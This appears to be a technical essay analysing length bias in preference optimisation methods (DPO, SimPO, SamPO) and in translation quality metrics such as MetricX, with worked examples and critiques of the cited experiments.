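Calculating Z(x) exactly would require a sum over every possible response. However, it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm turns it into a sum:

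implicit reward = β × Σ log(π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t))

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a token has a probability of 0.3 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference model, its log-ratio is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reached the same sum in *From r to Q* by treating each token as a separate decision. The summed log-ratios, multiplied by β, equal the total of the token rewards minus the value of the starting position. That value is again the same for both responses, so it cancels. According to the theory, then, a response's score should be a sum.

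Length-normalised DPO divides each response's sum by its number of tokens:

length-normalised implicit reward = (β / T) × Σ log(π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t))

### How a length gap enters the margin

The DPO margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this margin depends on length even without bias in the labels. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02, the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of 0.01, and β is 0.1. The summed log-ratios are 6 and 1, so the margin is 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5. By the algebra above, 0.2 of this comes from the higher average log-ratio and 0.3 from the length gap.

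If the lengths are swapped but the averages stay the same, the sums are 2 for the chosen response and 3 for the rejected one, and the margin is −0.1. The chosen response is still better per token, but its implicit reward is now lower than that of the rejected response.

Lu and colleagues' equations only partly support their conclusion that pairs with a longer chosen response contribute more to training and so make the model verbose. When the chosen response is longer, training does push up the probabilities of more tokens. But DPO also multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which is 0.38 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second, so this factor gives more influence to the second pair, whose chosen response is shorter.

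The direction of the bias can also change. The model usually starts training identical to its reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and length has no effect on the margin. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues report that the choice of reference model can make implicit rewards decline during training. If the typical log-ratio falls below zero, the length term favours shorter responses.

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, is one of two corrections they consider. The other is averaging. They divide each sum by its length and multiply by the mean length of the pair, just as Yang and colleagues do:

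margin = β × ((T_w + T_l)/2) × (S_w/T_w − S_l/T_l)

S_w and S_l are the summed log-ratios of the chosen (winning) and rejected (losing) responses, and T_w and T_l are their lengths. Both pairs in the example have a margin of 0.2.

For the longer response, SamPO instead sums the log-ratios of a random sample of tokens, drawn from the whole response and equal in number to the tokens in the shorter one. In the example, SamPO would use all 100 log-ratios from the shorter response and 100 of the 300 from the longer one, giving an expected margin of 0.1 in either case. The expected result is therefore the same as with averaging, except that SamPO multiplies by the shorter length instead of the mean length.

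Lu and colleagues say they prefer sampling because averaging loses the variation among tokens. This is a weak argument against averaging in particular, since a sum also reduces all the tokens to a single number. In practice, the two methods differ in how they weight tokens in the gradient. Averaging gives every token in the 300-token response two-thirds of its usual weight and every token in the 100-token response double. Sampling keeps a random third of the longer response's tokens at full weight and gives the rest none.

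### SimPO: averaging without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and used the average log-probability of the response as its reward:

SimPO reward = (β / T) × Σ log π(y_t)

loss = −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin. Suppose β is 2, γ is 0.5, and the average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the chosen response and −1.3 for the rejected one. The rewards are −2.0 and −2.6, so the difference is 0.6 and the loss is 0.64. Without γ the loss would be 0.44, so the margin strengthens the training signal to separate responses that the model already ranks correctly.

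Averaging matters more here than in DPO. Log-probabilities are negative because probabilities are below 1, so their sum falls with every token. If the chosen response in the example has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their summed log-probabilities are −300 and −130. The longer response scores far lower, although its average log-probability per token is higher (−1 against −1.3). In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes most of this effect, because both models give a long response a low total.

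Summed log-probabilities favour short responses, but Meng and colleagues found that SimPO without dividing by length produced a model that wrote longer, worse text. They explain that when the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate its token probabilities to make up for the lower sum that comes with length. So a score and a model trained with it can have opposite length biases.

Meng and colleagues note that RRHF and ORPO used length-normalised likelihoods before SimPO, and *RainbowPO* (2024) derives a mathematical link between the ORPO and SimPO losses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the 1/T factor also appears in SimPO's gradient. Other things being equal, each token in a 500-token response therefore has a fifth of the influence of a token in a 100-token response.

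### Objection: the average is not the reward in DPO's derivation

DPO depends on the β log Z(x) term cancelling when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and dividing by length prevents this when their lengths differ. Suppose both responses should receive a reward of 5, and β log Z(x) is 3. Both implicit rewards are then 2, so the responses correctly tie. If they have 100 and 200 tokens, division gives 0.02 and 0.01, so the shorter one ranks higher. If both should receive a reward of only 1, the implicit rewards are −2 and division gives −0.02 and −0.01, so the longer one ranks higher. Dividing by length is also equivalent to using a penalty strength of β/T for a response of T tokens, but the derivation requires the same β for every response to a prompt.

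Defenders of averaging can reply that the derivation does not guarantee an unbiased reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, including a reward for length, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. If the labels favour long responses, the theoretically correct sum will reproduce that preference.

The token-level theory also assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of its token rewards, as *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) states explicitly. People may not judge the quality of a response that way.

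Meng and colleagues argue that a model's training reward should match the quantity that guides its generation, which they describe as approximately the average log-likelihood. They also argue that DPO's reward often ranks a pair of responses differently from that average. This is a good argument when the model uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and commonly ranks them by average log-probability. It is weaker for ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time and never calculates an average.

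### Objection: easy filler can raise an average

Adding a token raises the summed reward if the token's own reward is above zero, but it raises the average reward if the token's reward is above the current average. Suppose a 20-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, for a total of −30. Adding a stock closing sentence of 20 highly predictable tokens, at −0.1 each, lowers the total to −32 but raises the average to −0.8. The SimPO reward, which is proportional to the average, moves nearly halfway to zero even though the answer is no better.

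Length-normalised DPO is less exposed to this. Both the trained model and the reference model assign high probability to the closing sentence, so its log-ratios are close to zero and pull the average towards zero. Padding would then lower a positive score and raise a negative one.

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) plotted average uncertainty per token against length for responses in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Uncertainty tended to fall as length increased for both base models they tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Longer responses therefore tend to get a higher average log-probability, even without deliberate padding. The trend may partly reflect differences in content between long and short responses.

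One defence of averaging is that nobody can add filler to the responses in a fixed set of training pairs. The risk of filler is greater if developers later use the average to choose among new responses, or train a model to maximise it.

### Objection: averaging may encourage truncated answers

Gupta and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same trend. They conjecture that, for at least some coherent responses, uncertainty per token falls as length grows. Shorter responses would then have lower average log-probabilities. Training with an averaged score lowers this average for rejected responses, so they argue that a model can reduce its loss by ending bad responses early instead of learning what is wrong with them. In their proof, the loss falls as the uncertainty of rejected responses rises, and uncertainty falls as length rises. Multiplying these two negative effects gives a positive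 one, so the loss rises with the length of the rejected responses.

The proof assumes that training can change the length of a rejected response, but in an ordinary preference dataset that length is fixed. Training changes only the probabilities of the response's tokens, including the final token that marks its end. Lowering the probability of a rejected response would, if anything, make the model less likely to stop where that response stopped. The argument is stronger when the model writes new responses between rounds of training, because their lengths can then change. Gupta and colleagues also accept that the conjecture may fail for incoherent text, unfamiliar subjects or adversarial prompts.

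They do not recommend going back to sums. By their own analysis, summed log-probabilities reward short responses even more directly, so they keep the average and add a penalty for stopping early:

penalty = λ × P(end at T) × max(0, target length − T)

P(end at T) is the probability that the model ends the response where it actually ended, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If that is 300 tokens, a 100-token response has a penalty of 200λ × P(end at 100), and the longest response has none. This pushes the model towards longer responses whether or not the extra length is useful, so it could replace one length bias with another.

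### Why an ordinary reward model has nothing to average

An ordinary reward model outputs a single score at the last token without adding up token rewards, so it has no sum to average. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped the aggregation function when they tested a version of their evaluator with one reward per response. Lu and colleagues likewise consider the length dependence in DPO's formula a problem that single-output reward models do not have. These models can still learn a length bias from their training data.

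Developers could still divide the single output by length, but this makes sense only if the network has learned to produce a total that grows in proportion to length. Nothing in its design ensures this, and its output might behave more like an average or depend mostly on the worst sentence. Token rewards don't require this assumption, because their sum grows with the number of terms by construction and dividing by T reverses that growth.

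Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so division would also pull the scores of long responses, good or bad, towards an arbitrary point. Averaging token rewards would not do this, because two responses with the same average token reward get the same score at any length.

If developers divide the network's output by response length during training, the network can in principle cancel the division by producing larger outputs for longer responses. It would then have to learn a dependence on length that it did not need before. To use averaging as Yang and colleagues intend, developers have to redesign the reward model to score each token or phrase separately.

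## Retraining a translation metric to predict errors per unit of length

*Penalizing Length* appears to be the only published work that trains an evaluator on a target divided by length. Zhang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, retrained MetricX to predict error density instead of a total error score. They had first run the concatenation and matched-paraphrase tests on existing evaluators, and the retraining result is only as reliable as those tests.

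### Scores fall as correct text accumulates

For the concatenation test, the researchers used WMT24++, a collection of professional translations and post-edits from English into 55 languages and dialects. They picked ten widely spoken target languages and took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long. Because the segments are consecutive, subject and style hardly change as the passages grow. MetricX-24 QE reads at most 512 tokens, so they dropped any document whose five segments totalled more than 500 tokens.

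The table below shows how much scores fell from one segment to five, on a 100-point scale, with the range across the ten languages. It also shows how often each evaluator preferred the shorter version in the matched-paraphrase test, where 50% means no preference.

| Evaluator | Drop from one segment to five | Prefers shorter, out of English | Prefers shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 to 8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
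| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | not tested | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 to 9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Judge, Qwen3-8B | 5.4 to 13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7 to 5.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.8 to 8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash | not tested | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also compared MetricX-24 QE's scores document by document. The five-segment passage scored lower than the single segment in 80.1% of 472 cases, ranging from 68.8% in Arabic to 90.7% in Japanese. If the scores only fluctuated at random, they would fall about half the time. The 472 cases are not fully independent, because they are translations of roughly fifty English documents into ten languages, but the pattern holds in every language.

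When the researchers inserted errors into the first segment of German and Chinese passages, major errors made MetricX-24's decline shallower, while minor ones left it about as steep as before. The researchers suggest that a major error gives the metric a strong signal that outweighs the effect of length. If so, the length penalty falls mostly on good translations, which is a problem now that good translations are common. The fine-tuned Gemini judge showed no such consistent pattern.

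Judges can also mark too few errors. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that language-model judges mark fewer errors as the input grows and rank translation systems less accurately. The two findings are compatible, since a judge may overlook real errors in a long text and still invent some in a clean one. A score that stays level as clean text gets longer would therefore not prove that an evaluator handles long texts well.

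### How clean the test passages are

The concatenation test depends on the added segments being free of errors. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the WMT24++ translators saw the full document and that the post-edits were often complete rewrites. However, in the more recent *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) built a benchmark on the same post-edits and describe them as high in quality but not free of errors.

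They also looked at how professional raters had marked the human reference translations in earlier WMT campaigns. In 2024, the raters found at least one error in 41.9% of reference segments for English to German and 18.6% for English to Spanish. The best machine translation system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs that year.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each flawed segment contains one minor error, worth 4 points on the 100-point scale. Adding four segments would then lower the true score by about 3.0 points in Spanish (4 × 0.186 × 4) and 6.7 in German, or by 1.5 and 3.4 points if the post-editors removed half of the errors. MetricX-24's scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points.

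So real errors may explain more of the decline than Zhang and colleagues allow, although they could hardly produce the Qwen judge's 13.5-point drop. The comparison is loose, because the raters marked the 2024 references and not the post-edits, and a punctuation slip takes off much less than 4 points. Even so, the measured drops are best read as upper limits on length bias. If long passages do contain a few more errors, a remedy that kept scores perfectly level across lengths would make the evaluator too lenient on long passages.

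### Two wordings of the same passage

The matched-paraphrase test avoids this problem because both texts translate the same source. Zhang and colleagues cut the WMT24++ texts into chunks of 200 to 500 tokens and had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rephrase each translation five times. They scored the rephrasings with the reference-based version of MetricX and kept the best two. They discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1 as near-duplicates and pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.0 as unequal in quality.

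That left 1,851 pairs. Two professional bilingual annotators per language pair then assessed both versions without knowing which the researchers had labelled as shorter. The researchers kept a pair only if both annotators judged the versions equal, which removed 92 and left 1,759.

The filter relies on a close relative of one of the metrics under test, so it may have removed the pairs on which MetricX-24 QE had its strongest preferences. The annotators accepted 95% of the pairs, which is surprisingly high given that Zhang and colleagues note that professional raters often disagree about minor errors. Perhaps most of the rephrasings were nearly flawless, or perhaps the annotators counted pairs with small differences as equal.

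The preferences are mostly small. Over all 1,759 pairs, MetricX-24 QE preferred the shorter version 54.2% of the time, CometKiwi 55.3% and xCOMET-XL 53.2%. Sampling error for this many pairs is a little over 2 points either way, so all three preferences are probably real. Gemini-2.5-Flash leaned further in the opposite direction, choosing the shorter version only 41.5% of the time. The judges built on Llama and Qwen had no visible preference, but the scoring program often couldn't read their output and could use only 731 and 940 pairs respectively.

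Results for single languages are less reliable. With about 88 pairs for each language and direction, an unbiased evaluator's result would differ from 50% by more than 5 points roughly a third of the time. MetricX-24's 47.3% for German and 60.6% for Spanish may therefore reflect little more than chance, but CometKiwi's 75.7% for Japanese to English is too far from 50% to be mostly chance.

Some languages naturally need more words than others, so the researchers checked whether this explained the evaluators' preferences for the shorter version. They found no consistent relationship between each language's usual expansion and each evaluator's preference.

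The Qwen judge had the largest drops in the concatenation test but showed almost no preference between paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tests probe "distinct axes", the amount of content and the wordiness of fixed content. Improvement on one test is therefore weak evidence of improvement on the other.

### The diagnosis: few long texts without errors

Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX-24's decline to the shortage of long, error-free translations in its training data.

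Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 in two stages, starting from the multilingual language model mT5. The first stage used overall marks from 0 to 100 that WMT raters gave between 2015 and 2022, covering nearly 50 language pairs. The second used MQM scores from 2021 and 2022 in only four language pairs: English to German, Russian and Chinese, and Chinese to English. They left out the MQM scores from 2020 because the metric performed better without them. To preserve the metric's performance in the other languages, they added one overall mark for every four MQM scores, converting the marks to the MQM scale of 0 to 25.

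Some of the synthetic examples that Juraska and colleagues added bear on length. Some are human reference translations labelled with a perfect score of 0, which could in principle train the metric to give long texts perfect scores, but these were as rare in the second stage as the other synthetic examples. Others are translations with a sentence or the ending removed, which carry a penalty of 5 to 25 points. These should train the metric to penalise translations that are too short, so they cannot explain a preference for shorter paraphrases. Juraska and colleagues also prepared examples with the whole translation repeated twice, scored 25, but did not use them in the final models, so these cannot have trained MetricX-24 to penalise long texts.

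The training data thus fit both the diagnosis and a simpler explanation. WMT raters in 2021 and 2022 mostly scored single sentences, so a passage of five segments, flawless or not, is longer than most of what MetricX-24 was trained on in its second stage. The metric may be unreliable on long texts because it was trained on few of them, in which case adding long texts of every quality would help as much as adding flawless ones.

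A more direct test would be to add long error-free passages to the training set and leave the target unchanged. If the decline then disappeared, the shortage of such passages would be a convincing explanation for it. Training on error density instead changes the quantity that the metric has to predict.

### Larger models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the bias towards shorter translations arises because the network is too small to separate length from quality. They compared the three public sizes of MetricX-24, called Large, XL and XXL, the last of which has 13 billion parameters. For translations out of English, the three models rated the shorter version better in 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of pairs respectively. The larger models were no less biased, so the researchers concluded that the cause lies in the training data that all three share.

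The comparison of the three model sizes uses the matched-paraphrase test, but the diagnosis is about the decline on accumulating text. The researchers themselves say these are different effects, and a larger model might be better at one and no better at the other. Running the concatenation test on all three sizes would have checked the diagnosis directly. The differences between sizes are also small, and with about 880 pairs, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way. The figures therefore show that the preference does not shrink much with size, but not that it grows.

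Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause. The three models share an architecture, loss and input limit as well as their data, and any of these could produce a bias that persists across sizes.

### Training on density

Zhang and colleagues trained a MetricX QE model on human error scores divided by segment length. They then multiplied its predictions by length to compare them with the ordinary model's scores.

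Dividing by length would distort the overall marks in MetricX-24's training mixture, because they do not grow with the number of errors as MQM scores do. A mark of 80 out of 100 converts to 5 points for a segment of any length, so dividing by length gives 0.5 for a ten-token segment and 0.05 for a hundred-token one, although the raters thought them equally good. If the retrained model used the same mixture as MetricX-24, about a fifth of its second-stage ratings would have had this flaw, and a version trained on MQM scores alone might do better.

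The researchers first plotted the distribution of the retrained model's predicted error densities separately for texts of different lengths. The curves coincided, as they do for human ratings. The ordinary model's curves differed because it predicted higher error levels for longer texts than the human ratings justified.

This is a useful check, but an evaluator can pass it without being accurate. If it assigned each text a density drawn at random from the human ratings, its curves would match perfectly even though its scores would be worthless. Matching curves rule out one kind of systematic error, in which the evaluator rates long texts as a group too harshly or too leniently.

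If every translation had the same steady error rate, the error densities of longer texts would cluster more tightly. Human curves that coincide across text lengths therefore suggest that most of the spread comes from some translations being better throughout than others.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the concatenation test. Density training reduced the bias for passages of more than three segments. They report no improvement for shorter passages (up to about three to six sentences). The experiment supports the claim that normalisation reduced the penalty for the longest passages in a test that stops at 500 tokens. This is weaker than the claim in their abstract that normalisation "effectively decouples error prediction from sequence length".

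The benefit may be limited because the predicted error density is multiplied by length to convert it back to an ordinary score. Even a tiny density on clean text then becomes a penalty that grows with every segment, so the retrained model can improve on the ordinary one only where the ordinary model's penalty grows faster. The unconverted densities, which the researchers did not publish, would show whether the remaining decline comes from the model or from the multiplication.

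### The effect on accuracy

An evaluator with less length bias is of little use if it agrees less with human raters. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the two models on standard WMT tests, using single sentences and blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and pairwise accuracy for individual translations.

| Test data | Soft pairwise accuracy, ordinary | Soft pairwise accuracy, density-trained | Change | Pairwise accuracy, ordinary | Pairwise accuracy, density-trained | Change |
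|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 86.89 | 87.76 | +0.87 | 58.81 | 58.87 | +0.06 |
| Blocks of up to 500 tokens | 87.22 | 87.66 | +0.44 | 66.38 | 65.45 | −0.93 |
| Blocks of up to 1,000 tokens | 86.62 | 86.57 | −0.05 | 71.55 | 70.67 | −0.88 |
| Blocks of up to 2,000 tokens | 85.86 | 84.70 | −1.16 | 74.53 | 73.09 | −1.44 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that no figure moved by more than 1.5 points and conclude that reducing the bias did not lower agreement with human judgment. This is right for single sentences, where the ranking of systems may even have improved slightly. But agreement seems to have fallen on longer texts, the very ones the intervention should help. The change in soft pairwise accuracy gets worse with each increase in length, from a gain of 0.87 on sentences to a loss of 1.16 on the longest blocks. Pairwise accuracy fell on all three block sizes, and fell most on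 the longest.

Losses of this size may only reflect variation between training runs. When Juraska and colleagues compared two versions of MetricX-24, they treated changes of up to 0.4 points in pairwise accuracy on segments, and up to 2.9 points on systems, as normal variation between runs. By that standard, the drop of 1.16 in soft pairwise accuracy could be noise, but the drops of 0.9 to 1.4 in pairwise accuracy look too large to be. However, a test set yields far fewer 2,000-token blocks than sentences, so results on blocks should vary more. The three block sizes also regroup the same kind of data, so a single chance effect may explain the losses at all three.

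MetricX-24 improved on its predecessor by 1 to 2 points of pairwise accuracy on segments, so a loss of 1.44 points, if real, would cancel about a year of development on long documents. The tests differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that "within 1.5 points" is less reassuring than it seems.

A squared loss on density implies a 1/L² weighting, which could explain a real drop in performance because it penalises errors on long texts less. The overlapping human curves count somewhat against this explanation, because they suggest the kind of noise that makes such a weighting reasonable. Input limits might matter too. The released MetricX-24 reads 512 tokens of each text, and if the retrained model had the same limit, it would have estimated the density of a 2,000-token block from its opening and multiplied that by the length of the whole block.

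Pairwise accuracy would improve little even if density training removed all length bias. When a test compares translations of the same source, their lengths are similar, so a length penalty affects both about equally. The test can therefore show whether the metric has become worse at judging content, but most of the gain from scoring long texts more fairly would appear in comparisons between different sources.

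The evidence that retraining reduces length bias comes from the concatenation test, which covers passages of at most 500 tokens. The largest accuracy losses occur on blocks of up to 2,000 tokens, and nobody has yet measured the retrained model's length bias on documents of that size.

### Other information that reduces the decline

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of MetricX-24 to measure how much a reference translation helps. One receives a reference, one receives only the source, and the third is a hybrid trained to work with or without a reference. All three declined, but the versions with access to a reference declined less.

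The researchers suggest that the reference indicated a suitable length, but it may also have closely resembled the translation under test. WMT24++ contains both an original human translation and a post-edited version of it, and Juraska and colleagues had trained MetricX-24 to give a perfect score to copies of the reference. If the researchers scored one human version against the other, the metric could have given high scores wherever the post-editor had changed little, regardless of quality. A reference by an unrelated translator would be a better test.

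References are a poor substitute for an unbiased QE metric. Often no reference exists, and references have their own faults. When Kim and colleagues replaced the names of people and places in references with other names, the reference-based MetricX-24 scored the same translation higher with the corrupted reference than with the original in 23% of cases.

### How the claims changed between versions

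Zhang and colleagues first released the work in October 2025. The latest version is undated but appeared after 2 April 2026. They originally presented length normalisation as a way to mitigate the bias, but in the latest version they call it a "diagnostic intervention", a test of whether the bias comes from the training data. Only the latest version includes the accuracy table.

Describing density training as a diagnostic intervention instead of a remedy is more modest, and it changes what the experiment has to prove. A remedy must work across the lengths users care about without harming accuracy, whereas a diagnostic intervention only has to change the bias in the direction the diagnosis predicts. Density training did this, but it probably would have done so under other diagnoses too. If the cause were unfamiliar lengths instead of a shortage of flawless long texts, a target with the same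 typical value at every length would help for the same reason.

The researchers also weakened their claim about paraphrases. In October 2025, they reported a general preference for shorter translations. In the latest version, the preference is smaller and depends on the evaluator, with Gemini-2.5-Flash favouring longer translations. The main addition to the method is a check by human annotators, but it cannot account for the whole change. Even if MetricX-24 QE had preferred the shorter version in all 92 pairs that the annotators rejected, its overall preference would have been 56.5% before the check, compared with 54.2% after it.

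The paraphrases are also new, because the model that wrote them, Qwen3.5, dates from February 2026. Differences in how models shorten a text may matter as much as the human check. One model might drop small details, for instance, while another only tightens the phrasing. The size of the preference could therefore change again with another rephrasing model, which makes it hard to generalise.

### What remains untested

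The largest gap is that Zhang and colleagues report no matched-paraphrase result for the retrained model. There is reason to expect a bad one, because when two translations have the same predicted density, multiplying by length gives the shorter one the better score. Any margin counts as a win in this test, so a model that always predicted equal densities for equally good translations would choose the shorter one every time. If the retrained model behaves this way, density training would shift the bias from accumulated content to wording. Using the length of the source text instead would prevent this.

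This effect would matter most to developers who use a QE metric to choose among several translations of one sentence. They never compare a short document with a long one, so they would gain little from a smaller penalty on longer text, and they could end up with a system that prefers terse translations. Someone filtering a collection of documents by quality does need to compare documents of different lengths, so the smaller penalty would help them more.

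The experiment also covers only one metric family. CometKiwi and xCOMET have different architectures and training data, and nobody appears to have retrained them on density. The method does not apply in this form to judges built by prompting a language model, because they have no numerical target to divide. The researchers work at or with Google, which develops MetricX. This gave them the means to retrain it (a full run of MetricX-24 takes 256 TPU chips), but it also makes an independent replication more valuable.

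No such replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other work from that year divides by length when calculating a final score, which leaves the evaluator unchanged. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) scores literary translations by dividing weighted errors by document length in tokens. *LQM* (2026), which presents a scheme for annotating translation errors, warns that normalising sentence by sentence can distort the scores of very short or very long segments. As a check, it divides total errors by total tokens across the test set. It also splits the segments into short, medium and long groups and finds that the ranking of translation models stays largely the same.

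That warning also applies to density training, because the model has to fit extreme targets that come mostly from the shortest texts. Developers could limit the damage by leaving out very short segments or giving them less weight. Comparing these variants would show whether the accuracy losses on long blocks are unavoidable with this method or result from this particular way of training.

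## Experiments that replace the sum with an average

Experiments that replace a sum with an average rarely report the evaluator's ranking accuracy or the correlation between its scores and length. Most report the win rate and response length of the trained language model, which also depend on the optimiser, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the judge that picks the winners.

### Token rewards for summaries

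In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared the aggregation functions in a separately trained evaluator. They used T5-small, a small text-to-text model, both to write news summaries and to reward their tokens. The evaluator learned from sets of three sampled summaries ranked by Meteor, a metric that matches a summary's words with those of a reference. Its training used no human preferences. They then scored the trained summariser with ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, on two datasets with three random seeds each. The table gives ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words.

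| Training | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

Averaging beat summing by 0.24 to 0.43 points on both datasets and all three versions of ROUGE. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.09 points for either method, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It is small, though, as summing achieved 88% of averaging's ROUGE-1 gain over supervised training on CNN/DailyMail and 81% on XSum.

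The design was very unlikely to reveal a strong length bias. Yang and colleagues trained the summariser on reference summaries and used the evaluator only to weight the tokens in those summaries, dividing each token's reward by the total reward for its summary. The summariser therefore got no extra reward for writing a longer text.

Summing could still have done harm by making the token weights too even. Suppose two tokens have rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, so the second counts three times as much as the first. If longer summaries did better on Meteor and the evaluator learned to add 0.3 to every token reward, the second would count only 1.8 times as much. Completely even weights would amount to ordinary supervised training, and the scores for summing do lie between those for supervised training and averaging. This is only a conjecture, because the main results don't include the evaluator's ranking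 accuracy or the length of the summaries.

Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords can hardly identify a good summary. Length may be a simpler explanation. At the temperature they used, the soft maximum's length term makes it favour longer summaries at least twice as strongly as the sum does, and it performed worst. The soft minimum subtracts that term and so favours shorter summaries, although Yang and colleagues describe it as unaffected by length. It performed nearly as well as the average. Favouring long summaries seems to have hurt performance more here than favouring short ones.

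Yang and colleagues' other task was writing five-token prompts for a text classifier. Sum and average are equivalent at a fixed length, so this task cannot show which is better. Their human study of summaries compared the averaging method with other training methods but did not include the summed version.

### Phrase rewards for chat models

Yin and colleagues trained evaluators with averaged phrase rewards on a large collection of preference data, then used PPO to train chat models against them. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. It has both a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The table shows the results for Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

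| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 |
| One score per response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 |
| One score per sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 |
| One score per token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 |
| One score per phrase | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 |
| Average phrase score, given once per response | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 |

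Phrase rewards gave the best win rates, but Yin and colleagues did not train a version that sums them. The result therefore supports scoring phrases but is little evidence for or against averaging.

The last row is more informative about the evaluator, because there PPO received the averaged score as a single reward for the whole response, as it would from an ordinary reward model. The responses were 4% shorter than with the ordinary reward model, and the length-controlled win rates were nearly equal. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the win rates were 30.9% and 31.3%, and the average lengths were 620 and 623 tokens. An averaging evaluator thus produced almost the same chat model as one with a single output. The advantage of phrase rewards must have come mainly from giving PPO more detailed feedback.

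Averaging had no consistent effect on response length. Compared with the ordinary reward model, token rewards shortened answers by 10% for Phi3-mini and 21% for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, but lengthened them by 9% for Phi3.1-mini.

Another of their experiments kept the same evaluator and changed only how PPO distributed each phrase's reward among its tokens. Splitting the reward evenly produced the average of 2,257 characters in the table. Responses averaged 1,795 characters when every token received the full reward, and 2,666, almost 50% more, when one token received it and the rest received zero. Yin and colleagues found that long responses in training often contained a few phrases with very negative rewards. Repeating these rewards for every token penalised long responses too strongly, while the zeros diluted the penalty.

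Without their step of normalising the phrase rewards before summing, the length-controlled win rate dropped from 31.05% to 19.64% and the average length rose to 2,446 characters. They designed the step after noticing that opening phrases such as greetings tend to receive low rewards.

This pattern can also give an averaged score a length bias. Suppose a greeting scores 0 and every later phrase scores 0.5. A five-phrase response then averages 0.40 and a twenty-phrase response averages 0.475, although the later phrases are equally good. Error density has the same problem when every text contains one fixed error. Yin and colleagues do not report how strongly their averaged scores correlate with length, so the size of this effect is unknown.

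They do show two evaluators' scores for a response that repeats a sentence. The phrase evaluator gave the repetitions low rewards, but the token evaluator gave high rewards to some of the repeated tokens. One chosen example proves little, but it illustrates that averaging cannot penalise padding unless the evaluator gives it low rewards.

### DPO with averaged or sampled log-ratios

For implicit rewards, Lu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They trained Tulu2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, with a version that takes the average over tokens and multiplies it by the mean length of the pair, and with SamPO, which sums over equal numbers of sampled tokens. All three runs used a β of 0.1. The last column is the mean score on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness.

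| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in tokens | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.99% | 5.09% | 262 | 49.69 |
| DPO, summed | 15.02% | 10.66% | 372 | 52.80 |
| DPO, averaged | 14.53% | 9.21% | 283 | 52.40 |
| SamPO | 17.60% | 11.77% | 339 | 52.99 |

Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers by 110 tokens, whereas averaging lengthened them by 21. The length-controlled win rate fell by half a point, which is well within the noise, since an iterative version of SamPO varied by 1.1 points across three random seeds on another model. In this experiment, averaging removed about four-fifths of the added length with little or no loss of quality.

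SamPO's length-controlled win rate was three points higher than averaging's. This is surprising, because the expected margins differ only by SamPO's smaller scaling factor, which acts much like a lower β for pairs of unequal length.

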